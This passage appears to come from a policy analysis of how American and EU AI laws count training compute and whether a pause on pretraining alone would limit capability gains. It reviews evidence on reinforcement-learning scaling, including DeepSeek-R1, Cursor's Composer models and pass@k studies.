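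The deletion matters because Illinois defines a frontier developer less precisely than the other states, and the deleted sentences had addressed the ambiguity this creates. In California and New York, the company itself must have used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the 10²⁶ test. Illinois's definition covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" in the definition of such a model. This could mean that the company must use 10²⁶ operations itself. But those specifications include the original training run, so it could also mean that any company that fine-tunes a model already above the threshold becomes a frontier developer. The narrower reading is more plausible, since the broader one would impose reporting duties on every small firm that adapts a very large open model.

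### One model under four laws

Suppose Alder, an invented company, pretrains a model with 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then adds RL. In the last two rows of the table, an unrelated company called Birch takes Alder's model after the first RL run and does the further training itself.

| Training | Total FLOP | European Union | California and New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder pretrains the model | 7 × 10²⁵ | Systemic-risk presumption applies | Not a frontier model | Not a frontier model |
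| Alder adds 2 × 10²⁵ of RL | 9 × 10²⁵ | No change | Not a frontier model | Not a frontier model |
| Alder adds another 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.05 × 10²⁶ | No change | Frontier model; Alder is a frontier developer | Frontier model; Alder is a frontier developer |
| Birch adds the 1.5 × 10²⁵ instead | 1.05 × 10²⁶ | Below one third, so Birch is probably not a provider | Frontier model only if Alder's RL counts too; neither company reaches 10²⁶ | As in California, but Birch's status is unclear |
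| Birch adds 3.5 × 10²⁵ instead | 1.25 × 10²⁶ | Above one third, so Birch becomes a provider | Frontier model; neither company reaches 10²⁶ | Frontier model; Birch's status is unclear |

When Alder does all the work, its American duties arise no later than partway through the second RL run. California and New York also count a developer as a frontier developer if it has started training and intends to use enough compute. If Alder planned both RL runs from the beginning, it may therefore have been a frontier developer from the first day of pretraining. If it decided on the second run only after seeing the results of the first, it became one when it made that decision. An outsider would have to see Alder's plans to know which date applies.

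The model from Birch's larger run is over 10²⁶ in total, but Alder used only 9 × 10²⁵ of that and Birch 3.5 × 10²⁵. Under the California and New York definitions, it is therefore a frontier model, but training it makes neither company a frontier developer. Neither would have to publish a transparency report for it unless one of them already qualified as a frontier developer because of another model. Birch's smaller run is harder to classify. The rule counts the original training run plus the modifications that "the developer" applies, and it isn't clear whether Birch must include RL that Alder applied. If not, Birch's total is only 8.5 × 10²⁵.

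Two companies could also arrange this deliberately. New York and Illinois define a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert, so a regulator there could argue for adding up the compute of companies that planned the work together. SB 53 has no such definition, and it combines the revenue of affiliated companies but does not explicitly combine their compute. On a literal reading, a corporate group could pretrain in one subsidiary and run RL in another without having the compute added together.

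The EU's one-third rule partly closes the gap, because Birch becomes a provider once it has used more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a third of Alder's total. But Birch might do three runs of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, which exceed that threshold only when added together. Birch would then become a provider only if the Commission treated the three runs as a single modification.

### Rollouts, failed runs and reward models

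The American laws count computing "for" reinforcement learning. Generating rollouts is part of RL, so the natural reading includes it, but none of the three acts mentions rollouts. If generation takes a quarter of RL compute, it accounts for nearly 9 × 10²⁴ of Alder's 3.5 × 10²⁵. Excluding it would lower the model's total from 1.05 × 10²⁶ to about 9.6 × 10²⁵, and Alder would no longer be a frontier model. Including discarded rollouts could raise the total. If Alder's figure covered only the rollouts it trained on, and three out of every four had been discarded, the full total would be about 1.3 × 10²⁶.

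Failed runs probably fall outside the American rule, which refers to a model's original training run and to modifications the developer applies. An abandoned run doesn't change the finished model, but failed runs can use a lot of compute, as they did in the Olmo 3 project. Some runs are harder to classify. If a developer tries five versions of an RL run and releases the best, the other four changed no released weights, but the developer needed them to find the one that worked.

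Training a reward model does not modify the model that Alder releases, but one could argue that the compute is still "for" RL. The EU's recital gives a stronger reason to count it, because a developer trains a reward model to improve another model's capabilities. Developers may use the same reward model for several products, and neither the recital nor the American acts explain how to divide its compute among them.

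The recital also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the American acts don't mention. If Alder had an older model write part of a new model's training data, the new model's total could be noticeably higher in Europe than in California.

The word "material" adds another uncertainty. The American rule's phrase "other material modifications" seems to imply that fine-tuning and RL are always material, but a developer could argue that a minor bug fix isn't. The compute for one fix would be trivial, but the total over hundreds of updates might not be.

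Developers currently settle most of these questions themselves. None of the three American acts expressly requires a developer to publish or file its compute total. A new office within the Department of Financial Services will administer New York's act. The act allows the office to consider further reporting requirements, so it could ask for a total broken down by stage. In Illinois, auditors will check whether large developers comply with the rules on frameworks and transparency reports, but the act doesn't expressly require them to check how a developer calculated its FLOP count.

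California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting no later than 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether people outside the company can verify the result. Developers can predict reasonably well whether the present rule will apply, because they plan their compute in advance, but the result is hard for outsiders to verify.

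### What a pause could borrow

A pause could name the later stages of training when it counts compute, as California's rule does. This would stop a developer from avoiding a compute limit by calling a run post-training. Three states have now enacted almost identical wording, which a federal law or an agreement between companies could copy.

California, New York and Illinois count compute from all training stages together, so their legislatures never had to decide where pretraining ends, and their acts define neither fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning. A pause on pretraining alone would need its own definition of pretraining, and borderline cases such as Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning would become legal disputes.

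A cumulative threshold also stops being informative once a model has crossed it. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A developer could double the compute in any of these models through RL without changing its legal status. A pause that allowed some fine-tuning would have to measure the compute added after a particular date or to a particular version of the model. The EU's one-third rule measures added compute, but the Commission uses it to decide which company has a provider's duties, not to decide how much extra training is safe. If applied to Alder's model after pretraining, the rule would allow 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than Alder's entire first RL run.

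The American states have also moved away from prohibitions. The first version of New York's act barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but even that version didn't ban training. The attorney general could seek a court order, and penalties ran up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final act dropped the ban and capped its main penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

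The remaining requirement is a filing in New York and Illinois, where a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement and payment of its share of the costs. This is the closest any of the four laws comes to a licence for training. But the statement identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts, not its training plans. Neither act expressly lets the state refuse a filing because of what the company intends to train, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid share.

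Uncertain definitions do less harm in laws of this kind than they would in a pause. If Alder can't tell whether its reward models count towards the 10²⁶ threshold, it can easily publish a transparency report anyway. Under a pause, the same uncertainty could lead Alder to cancel a lawful RL run or complete one that the pause was meant to prevent.

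## How large reinforcement-learning runs have become

The effect of a pretraining-only pause depends on how much training developers do after pretraining and how much they gain from it. In early 2025, the few RL runs with published compute figures used a small fraction of the compute used for pretraining. By 2026, Cursor, which makes AI coding software, was using several times as much compute for later training as its base model had taken to pretrain. The largest AI companies do not publish such a breakdown, so figures for their models are outside estimates, many by the research organisation Epoch AI.

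In the table, "disclosed" means the developer published the figure, and "estimated" means someone outside the company worked it out. For Phi-4-reasoning and Llama-Nemotron Ultra, the figures for later training cover only RL.

| Model | Training after pretraining | Pretraining | Later training as a share of pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | $294,000; about 6 × 10²³ FLOP | About $5.3 million; 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 5.5% by cost, 20% by FLOP | $294,000 disclosed; FLOP estimated |
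| Phi-4-reasoning, 2025 | Under 10²⁰ FLOP | Over 10,000 times as much | Under 0.01% | Estimated from disclosed settings |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra, 2025 | 140,000 chip-hours; about 10²³ FLOP | 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Under 1% | Chip-hours disclosed; FLOP estimated |
| OpenAI o3, April 2025 | Ten times as much RL as o1 | Unpublished | Unknown | Ratio disclosed, but its meaning inferred |
| Grok 4, 2025 | Part of a total of about $500 million | Part of the same total | Unknown | Estimated |
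| GPT-5, August 2025 | Part of a total probably below GPT-4.5's | Part of the same total | Unknown | Estimated |
| Composer 1.5, February 2026 | Unpublished | Unpublished | Over 100% | Disclosed |
| Composer 2, March 2026 | About three quarters of the total | About one quarter | About 300% | Disclosed |
| Composer 2.5, May 2026 | 85% of the total | 15% | About 570% | Disclosed |

### DeepSeek-R1 and the smaller runs

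R1 is the best-documented case, and it shows how wrong an outside estimate can be. Pretraining its base model, V3, took about 2.66 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, which Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* values at about $5.3 million, or $2 per hour. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates that the RL that followed used about 2 trillion rollout tokens and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and cost about $1 million. With V3's 37 billion active parameters, the formula given earlier yields about the same compute, 8 × 37 billion × 2 trillion = 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

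DeepSeek later disclosed a much lower cost. The supplement to the *Nature* version of the R1 paper puts it at $294,000, on top of the roughly $6 million spent on the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. At $2 per chip-hour, $294,000 would buy 147,000 chip-hours, or 5.5% of V3's total. DeepSeek trained R1 for 80 hours on 512 H800 chips, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. That is only 41,000 chip-hours, so the $294,000 must include other work, probably the earlier run in which DeepSeek applied RL directly to the base model.

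The settings that DeepSeek published for that earlier run also imply a lower figure. The run had about 5.3 million rollouts, each limited to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and 65,536 for the remaining 2,200. Even if every rollout had reached the limit, the run would have produced only 0.21 trillion tokens, about a tenth of Epoch AI's figure. At 10 FLOP per parameter and token, which includes the reference model, that is at most 8 × 10²² FLOP, or about 2.4% of pretraining. The later RL stages add to this, but the 80-hour run used less than a third of the disclosed chip time, so they are unlikely to make up the difference. Epoch AI's estimate therefore looks several times too high, and a regulator who had based a compute cap on it would have allowed that much more RL than DeepSeek needed.

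Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning had smaller RL stages relative to pretraining. Epoch AI estimates the compute for Phi's RL stage from its 90 steps, each with 64 problems and 8 attempts per problem. At about 10,000 tokens per attempt, the total is 460 million tokens, or 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP at 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Nemotron's scores were comparable to those of R1 and OpenAI's o1. However, Nvidia and Microsoft had first fine-tuned their models on reasoning examples generated by other companies' reasoning models, so their small RL stages don't show how much compute it takes to advance the frontier.

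### OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI's main disclosure about the size of its RL runs is a chart from the announcement of o3, its second major reasoning model. The chart plots scores on the AIME mathematics competition against training compute, and the final o3 used ten times as much as o1. The presenters did not say whether this meant RL compute or all training compute. Epoch AI infers that it meant RL, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart scored around 25% with about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, and a model with so little total training would probably have done very badly. The chart has no absolute figures, so it does not show how much compute o3's RL used relative to its pretraining.

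OpenAI released o3 four months after o1. Epoch AI reasoned that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would reach the scale of the largest training runs within about a year, then slow to the growth rate of overall training compute, about fourfold a year. A shortage of suitable problems might slow this growth sooner. In a January 2025 essay quoted by Epoch AI, Amodei wrote that RL spending was still small at every company but that they were working to raise it to "hundreds of millions and billions" of dollars.

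GPT-5 is the clearest sign that OpenAI shifted its effort from pretraining to later training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, although each earlier GPT model had taken more than the one before. Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made extra post-training so effective that developers could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could match one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. The factor of ten is rough because it rests on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

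OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't have time, because RL experiments are slower and more expensive on larger models and competitors were already ahead in coding. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone* that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as a disaster.

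Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 cost about $500 million to train, but does not divide that figure between stages. The total shows the scale of spending but is of little use for estimating how much of the training a pretraining-only pause would have stopped.

### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (February 2026) provides the clearest published evidence of a model whose post-training used more compute than its pretraining. Cursor reported increasing RL twentyfold over Composer 1 while keeping the same pretrained model. On Cursor's own benchmark, the new model improved most on difficult tasks. Cursor did not give FLOP figures or name the base model.

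Cursor built Composer 2, released in March, on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) made by the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor did not mention this at first. After users noticed, Lee Robinson, its vice president of developer education, acknowledged it and said that Kimi K2.5 accounted for only about a quarter of the compute in the final model (The Indian Express, *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks*, 2026). Moonshot confirmed the arrangement in a post quoted by Willison (2026).

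Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, published in May, describes a third model built from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint. Cursor trained it on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, and further training and RL accounted for 85% of the model's total compute. According to Cursor, its score rose from 61.7% to 69.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a command line, and from 52.2% to 63.2% on the harder tasks of Cursor's own benchmark. It roughly matched Anthropic's Opus 4.7 on both, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored much higher on Terminal-Bench, at 82.7%. The comparison uses the companies' own scores for the public tests, but *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 came third on a coding index run by the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis.

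Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters. If Moonshot trained it on 15 trillion tokens, that training would have used roughly 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Cursor's 85% of the total compute would be about 1.6 × 10²⁵. The total, about 1.9 × 10²⁵, is below the 10²⁶ threshold in the American state laws, and would stay below it even if the base model had taken four times as much compute. A model can therefore compete with the best at coding, mainly because of training after pretraining, and still not count as a frontier model under California law.

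### What the estimates leave out

Most of these figures cover only the training that produced the released model, not the experiments behind it. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments, rather than for final training runs or serving customers. Based on press projections, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 may therefore have cost more to develop than GPT-4.5 even if its final run was smaller.

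Even for a single final run, the uncertainty is large. To estimate the cost of GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days. The two low figures give a total of 86 million chip-hours, and the two high figures give nearly 400 million. An inspector with only such estimates could tell a run of GPT-4.5's size from one of R1's, but not whether a developer had exceeded a limit by 50%.

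Outsiders can't infer a model's RL budget from its abilities. For example, Epoch AI points out that Phi-4-reasoning scored impressively after a tiny RL stage. There seems to be no public estimate of the compute used to train the closed frontier models of 2026, either for RL or in total. The largest RL runs for which we have even a rough share of the budget are those of Cursor, a much smaller developer than OpenAI or Anthropic.

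### What a pretraining-only pause would have allowed

A pretraining-only pause would have allowed R1, because DeepSeek had already finished pretraining V3 and the large rise in AIME accuracy described earlier came from RL alone. It would also have allowed Composer 1.5, since Cursor says it kept the same pretrained model.

The step from o1 to o3 is less certain because it depends on which base model OpenAI used for o3. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* describes GPT-4o as a plausible but speculative base, and says it is "very possible" that OpenAI used GPT-4.1. GPT-4o was already available when OpenAI released o1, so if it was also the base for o3, a pretraining-only pause that began with o1's release would have allowed the whole tenfold increase in RL. If OpenAI built o3 on GPT-4.1, and GPT-4.1 came from a new pretraining run, the pause could have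 prevented that run.

GPT-5 is even harder to classify. Epoch AI found that OpenAI got a better model from less training compute, but OpenAI could equally have done this by reusing an old base model or by pretraining a new, smaller one. GPT-5 is therefore good evidence against using training compute as a proxy for capability, but weak evidence about what a ban on new pretraining would have allowed.

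According to Epoch AI, most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. A compute limit of three times GPT-4's level would have allowed most of them. A ban on all new frontier pretraining would have been stricter, because developers pretrained many new models in those years with better data and methods, without making the runs much larger.

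Composer 2 and 2.5 show that a ban also needs to define pretraining. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor gave Kimi K2.5 what it calls continued pretraining before starting RL. Cursor trained the model on a large, mostly code-based dataset, extended the length of text it could handle from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, and finished with a short period of supervised fine-tuning. Most of this is next-token prediction, as in pretraining, but applied to an existing model. The 85% for Composer 2.5 combines continued pretraining with RL, and Cursor has not published the split.

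If a pause defined pretraining as training that starts from random weights, all of Cursor's work would be allowed, but so would training an old base model on trillions of new tokens, which is much the same as pretraining a better one. If the pause instead banned next-token training on any frontier model, it would stop Cursor's continued pretraining and also supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same procedure. A workable definition would probably have to allow next-token training on existing models up to some amount of data or compute, so the pause would no longer be a simple ban on one stage.

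Cursor also took its base model from a company in another country. If American developers alone had agreed to stop pretraining, they could still have downloaded new open-weight models from China and applied their own RL to them. This would be a poor substitute for a developer that prefers its own base models, but Composer 2.5 shows that the approach can produce a competitive product.

### Why new base models still matter

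None of this means that pretraining has stopped working. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow found that GPT-4.5, often cited as a disappointment, performed about as well as its size predicted, or better. tmychow fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and extended it to GPT-4.5's pretraining compute, about ten times GPT-4's. On this view, developers turned to other training stages because they offered better performance for much less money. Scaling up pretraining as before would also have been extremely expensive. Transformer estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining.

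Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes a similar view. In early 2026 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that pretraining was "continuing to give us gains" and that performance on a wide variety of tasks now rose just as regularly with RL compute. He gave no figures, and he has a commercial interest in both kinds of progress. But Anthropic still plans to pretrain a new model after its delay, which suggests it doesn't think RL on its existing models is enough.

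Better base models may also make RL more productive. Cursor gave three copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model different amounts of continued pretraining, then put them through the same fine-tuning and RL. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the versions that predicted code better after fine-tuning also earned higher rewards after the same number of RL steps. The test covered only one small model in one domain. If the result holds at the frontier, a pause on pretraining alone would slow progress somewhat even while RL continued, because each RL run would start from an older base model than it otherwise would.

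It is unclear how quickly this would matter. During Composer 2's RL, its average score and its best score over several attempts both rose, so RL seems to have extended what the model could solve as well as making it more consistent. Cursor had apparently not reached the limit of that base model, since it made further gains from the same checkpoint two months later. But returns to RL may be poor at large scale. *How well does RL scale* argues that RL compute must increase tenfold to match the gain from tripling the compute used to run the model.

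Cursor has now decided to pretrain its own model. When it announced Composer 2.5, it said it was working with SpaceXAI, the AI division of SpaceX, to train a much larger model from scratch with ten times the total compute. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* later reported ten to twenty times the compute and a size comparable to the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A pause on pretraining alone would have allowed Composer 1.5 but blocked this model. Cursor had relied on post-training more heavily than any other developer with published figures, yet it evidently thought a new base model was worth the expense.

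## Experiments on how much capability post-training adds

Developers usually change the base model, the data and the methods at the same time, so their budgets for post-training don't show how much of a model's improvement came from it. Researchers can isolate the effect of RL with controlled experiments, in which they train one base model under fixed conditions and test it as the compute grows. In the published experiments, RL consistently makes models much more reliable at tasks they could already do occasionally. Results differ on how long the gains continue and on whether RL can teach a model to do something it couldn't do at all. Both questions affect how much a pause on pretraining alone would achieve.

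### How performance rises with RL compute

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out whether a developer can predict the result of a long RL run from its early stages. In most of their experiments, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 53,000 mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. They held back 1,000 of the problems for testing. Every 100 steps the model attempted each test problem 16 times, and its score was the average share of correct answers.

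The team varied the training method in short runs, combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, and then ran the recipe for 100,000 GPU-hours. By the team's count, DeepSeek used about as many GPU-hours, on older GPUs, when it applied RL directly to its base model.

Scores followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

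R is the score after C units of RL compute, R₀ is the score at the start, and A is the ceiling the score approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The estimated ceiling for ScaleRL was 0.61. Suppose a model with that ceiling starts at 0.25 and B is 2. When compute reaches C_mid, the score is 0.43. Doubling the compute raises it to 0.54, doubling again to 0.59, and a third doubling only to 0.60.

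Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the long run, and it closely predicted the other 50,000. From three repeats of the recipe, they estimated an error margin of about 0.02 for the ceiling. The method also worked on a much larger model, Llama 4 Scout, which surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute.

In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches, longer answers, a larger model and a different formula for the weight updates also raised it. Other choices, such as how to normalise the advantages, mainly changed how quickly the model reached it. These effects depend on the rest of the method, since most versions of ScaleRL with one ingredient removed still reached about the same ceiling. But the precision fix shows that a developer can get more capability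 from the same FLOP by improving the method, so a compute cap based on this year's curve may allow a larger gain next year.

Khatri and colleagues tested mainly on problems like those in the training set. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, checked whether such predictions hold for other tasks. They trained two copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, one on mathematics and one on mathematics and code. They fitted the first 200 steps of each run with both the S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, then continued training to step 350, nearly twice the compute.

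The S-curve and the line were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, the model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the line, which has no ceiling, while the other model flattened out as the S-curve would. Someone looking at the first half of a run may therefore be unable to tell whether progress is about to stop. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics but much less so for coding and planning.

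Shen and colleagues trained chess models with 36 combinations of pretraining and RL amounts. The better a base model predicted human moves, the higher it scored after a given amount of RL. Models pretrained on more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The same patterns held for a language model with a billion parameters, pretrained on between 10 and 200 billion tokens of mathematical text.

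This agrees with Cursor's small test, in which better base models made RL more productive. But Shen and colleagues also found that the best share of the budget to put into RL grew as the budget grew. For their model with 20 million parameters, it rose from 5% to 32%. So at large budgets, a pause on pretraining would not restrict RL, the stage where developers would increasingly want to put their compute anyway.

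### Ord's argument that RL scales poorly

Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* argues that RL improves scores predictably, but only with very large increases in compute. His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. In one, 100 times more inference compute raises the score on the AIME mathematics competition from roughly 20% to 80%. In the other, 100 times more RL compute raises it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% by RL alone would take 10,000 times more compute. OpenAI's later chart for o3 fits this estimate, since a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute took the score from about 26% to 88%.

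Ord then estimates how much more RL compute would match a new generation of pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before. According to earlier research, such a step is worth roughly 1,000 times more inference compute. If RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, matching the step would take a millionfold increase in RL compute.

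Scaling up RL looked cheap at first because developers began with so little of it. If a company spends 1% as much on RL as on pretraining, multiplying the RL by ten raises the total training cost from 1.01 to 1.10 times the cost of pretraining. Once it spends equal amounts on both, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total cost by 5.5. Ord read an xAI chart as suggesting that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. That November, he expected perhaps another jump or two in reasoning ability before cheap gains from RL ran out.

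He also argues that much of the gain from RL comes from longer reasoning when people use the model. He compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the earlier Sonnet it was probably made from. With answers of the same length, the reasoning model was only somewhat better. Most of its advantage came from making productive use of chains of thought about 30 times as long. A developer pays for RL once but for longer reasoning at every use. A model that has already learned to reason at length can therefore go on producing better results after a pause stops training, if its developer or customers pay for more inference.

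In reply to Ord, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls the evidence on RL thin, because Ord read the slopes from a few points and outsiders don't know the details that might have affected them. The reply also objects that OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis, though Ord reproduces a version of the chart with relative values.

A stronger objection is that training methods have improved. ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as that of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1. Doubling the slope halves the orders of magnitude of extra compute needed, which would turn Ord's 10,000-fold increase into a 100-fold one. The ScaleRL comparison used far less compute than training o1 or o3 did, so frontier developers may not have achieved the same improvement, but it shows that the 10,000-fold figure could quickly become outdated.

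Epoch AI also disputes that longer reasoning will stay expensive. It estimates, very roughly, that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of five to ten a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small, cheap models, and it accepts Ord's point that the gains from RL come largely through longer outputs.

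Amodei's remark to Patel that RL scales like pretraining is compatible with Ord's argument. Amodei described scores as log-linear in training, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points. Ord assumes the same relationship and objects to how much compute each step takes. Ord seems broadly right about the period from o1 to GPT-5, but his figures are too uncertain for a regulator to use in deciding how much RL it could safely permit, especially for a developer that still uses much less compute for RL than for pretraining.

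### The pass@k dispute

Researchers usually use pass@k to test whether RL creates abilities or only brings out existing ones. The model attempts each problem k times, and the problem counts as solved if at least one attempt is correct. Pass@1 measures how reliably the model solves problems, while pass@k with a large k measures its coverage, the range of problems it can solve at all.

If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Take an invented test with two problems:

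| | Problem 1, each attempt | Problem 2, each attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10% | 2% | 6% | 93% |
| After RL | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

RL has made this model five times as likely to succeed on a single attempt, but the model no longer solves a problem that the base model could usually solve within 100 attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, in models with up to 32 billion parameters. The RL-trained models solved more problems on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its RL-trained version. When the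 team trained a smaller model themselves, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

Yue and colleagues checked whether the base model was reaching correct answers by luck, since a model given hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess right. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school-level problems that the models had solved. The base model had produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. Programming tests, which are very hard to pass by luck, gave the same overall result.

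The team concluded that the base model limits what current RL can achieve, but that training on a stronger model's outputs can go beyond that limit. Part of their evidence is weak because they used only two competition problems to show that the base model would readily have produced the RL-trained model's answers. They also left open whether the result would change with much longer RL, or with RL in which a model interacts with an environment over many turns.

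A month later, Liu and colleagues reported that longer RL training led a model to solution strategies that its base model had not shown. Their study, ProRL, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks, as Khatri and colleagues describe it, with measures to keep the training stable and the outputs varied. A base model that small has a lot of room for improvement, however, so the result may be weaker evidence about frontier models.

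Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in one set of experiments. Most often, RL raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But on a task called BoxNet, which the base model rarely solved, training the Qwen model on mathematics raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. The effect also depended on the training data. On a set of programming contests, pass@k at large k moved in opposite directions for the Qwen model trained on mathematics and the one trained on mathematics and code.

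Their explanation is that RL changes how often a model chooses each of its existing strategies. Coverage at k attempts depends mostly on problems that the model solves about once in k attempts. If RL raises the chance of success on such a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, pass@100 (the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts) rises from 1% to 63%. RL would then seem to have created the ability in a test with 100 attempts, even though the base model would almost certainly solve the problem at least once in 100,000.

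The team also compared the methods the Qwen model used before and after RL, collecting 16 answers to each of 240 questions at both stages. After RL, the model used fewer methods per question, 2.66 on average instead of 3.24, but 12.7% of its answers used a method absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 base answers compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 answers after RL used binary search, which is usually much faster. Sixteen answers are too few to establish that the base model would never have used binary search, and the team relied on a language model to identify the methods.

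The chess experiments are useful because researchers can calculate the probability the model gives every legal move. Shen and colleagues counted a "tail discovery" whenever RL lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three. But a move with a 4% probability was already available to the model, so tail discoveries don't prove that RL created a new capability.

Overall, the evidence suggests that RL mostly makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce, though sometimes those answers were so unlikely before training that the ability is new for practical purposes. Whether a rare success is useful depends on whether someone can check the answers. A programmer with good automatic tests can run a model a thousand times and keep the code that works, but a model that is right once in a thousand attempts is no use to a patient who wants a diagnosis and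 can't tell which answer is correct.

### What each answer would mean for a pause

If RL only brings out abilities a model already has, a rule that compares single-attempt scores before and after training would overstate how much the training changed what the model can do. For the model in the table, the single-attempt score rises from 6% to 30%, so such a rule might forbid the training. A rule based on pass@100 would permit it because that score falls, although ordinary users would find the trained model far more capable. A regulator would need to decide whether to limit single-attempt performance or what the model can do given many attempts, and then measure the model with similar effort before and after training.

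If RL creates new abilities, a pause on pretraining alone would leave more room for capability gains, because the existing base models would put no clear limit on what developers could reach by further training. But the room for gains would be large even if RL doesn't create new abilities. Yue and colleagues found a gap of more than 40 percentage points between an RL-trained model's pass@1 and its base model's pass@256 with all six RL algorithms they tried. Better RL could close much of that gap without teaching the model to solve any new problems, and a pause on pretraining would allow all of that training.

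### Large effects from small runs

A pause could exempt small training runs on the assumption that they make little difference. Researchers had evidence against this assumption by December 2023, when *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* introduced a measure called compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the original training compute to match the improvement from post-training. If a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP performs as well after a little fine-tuning as a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would without it, the gain is 5.

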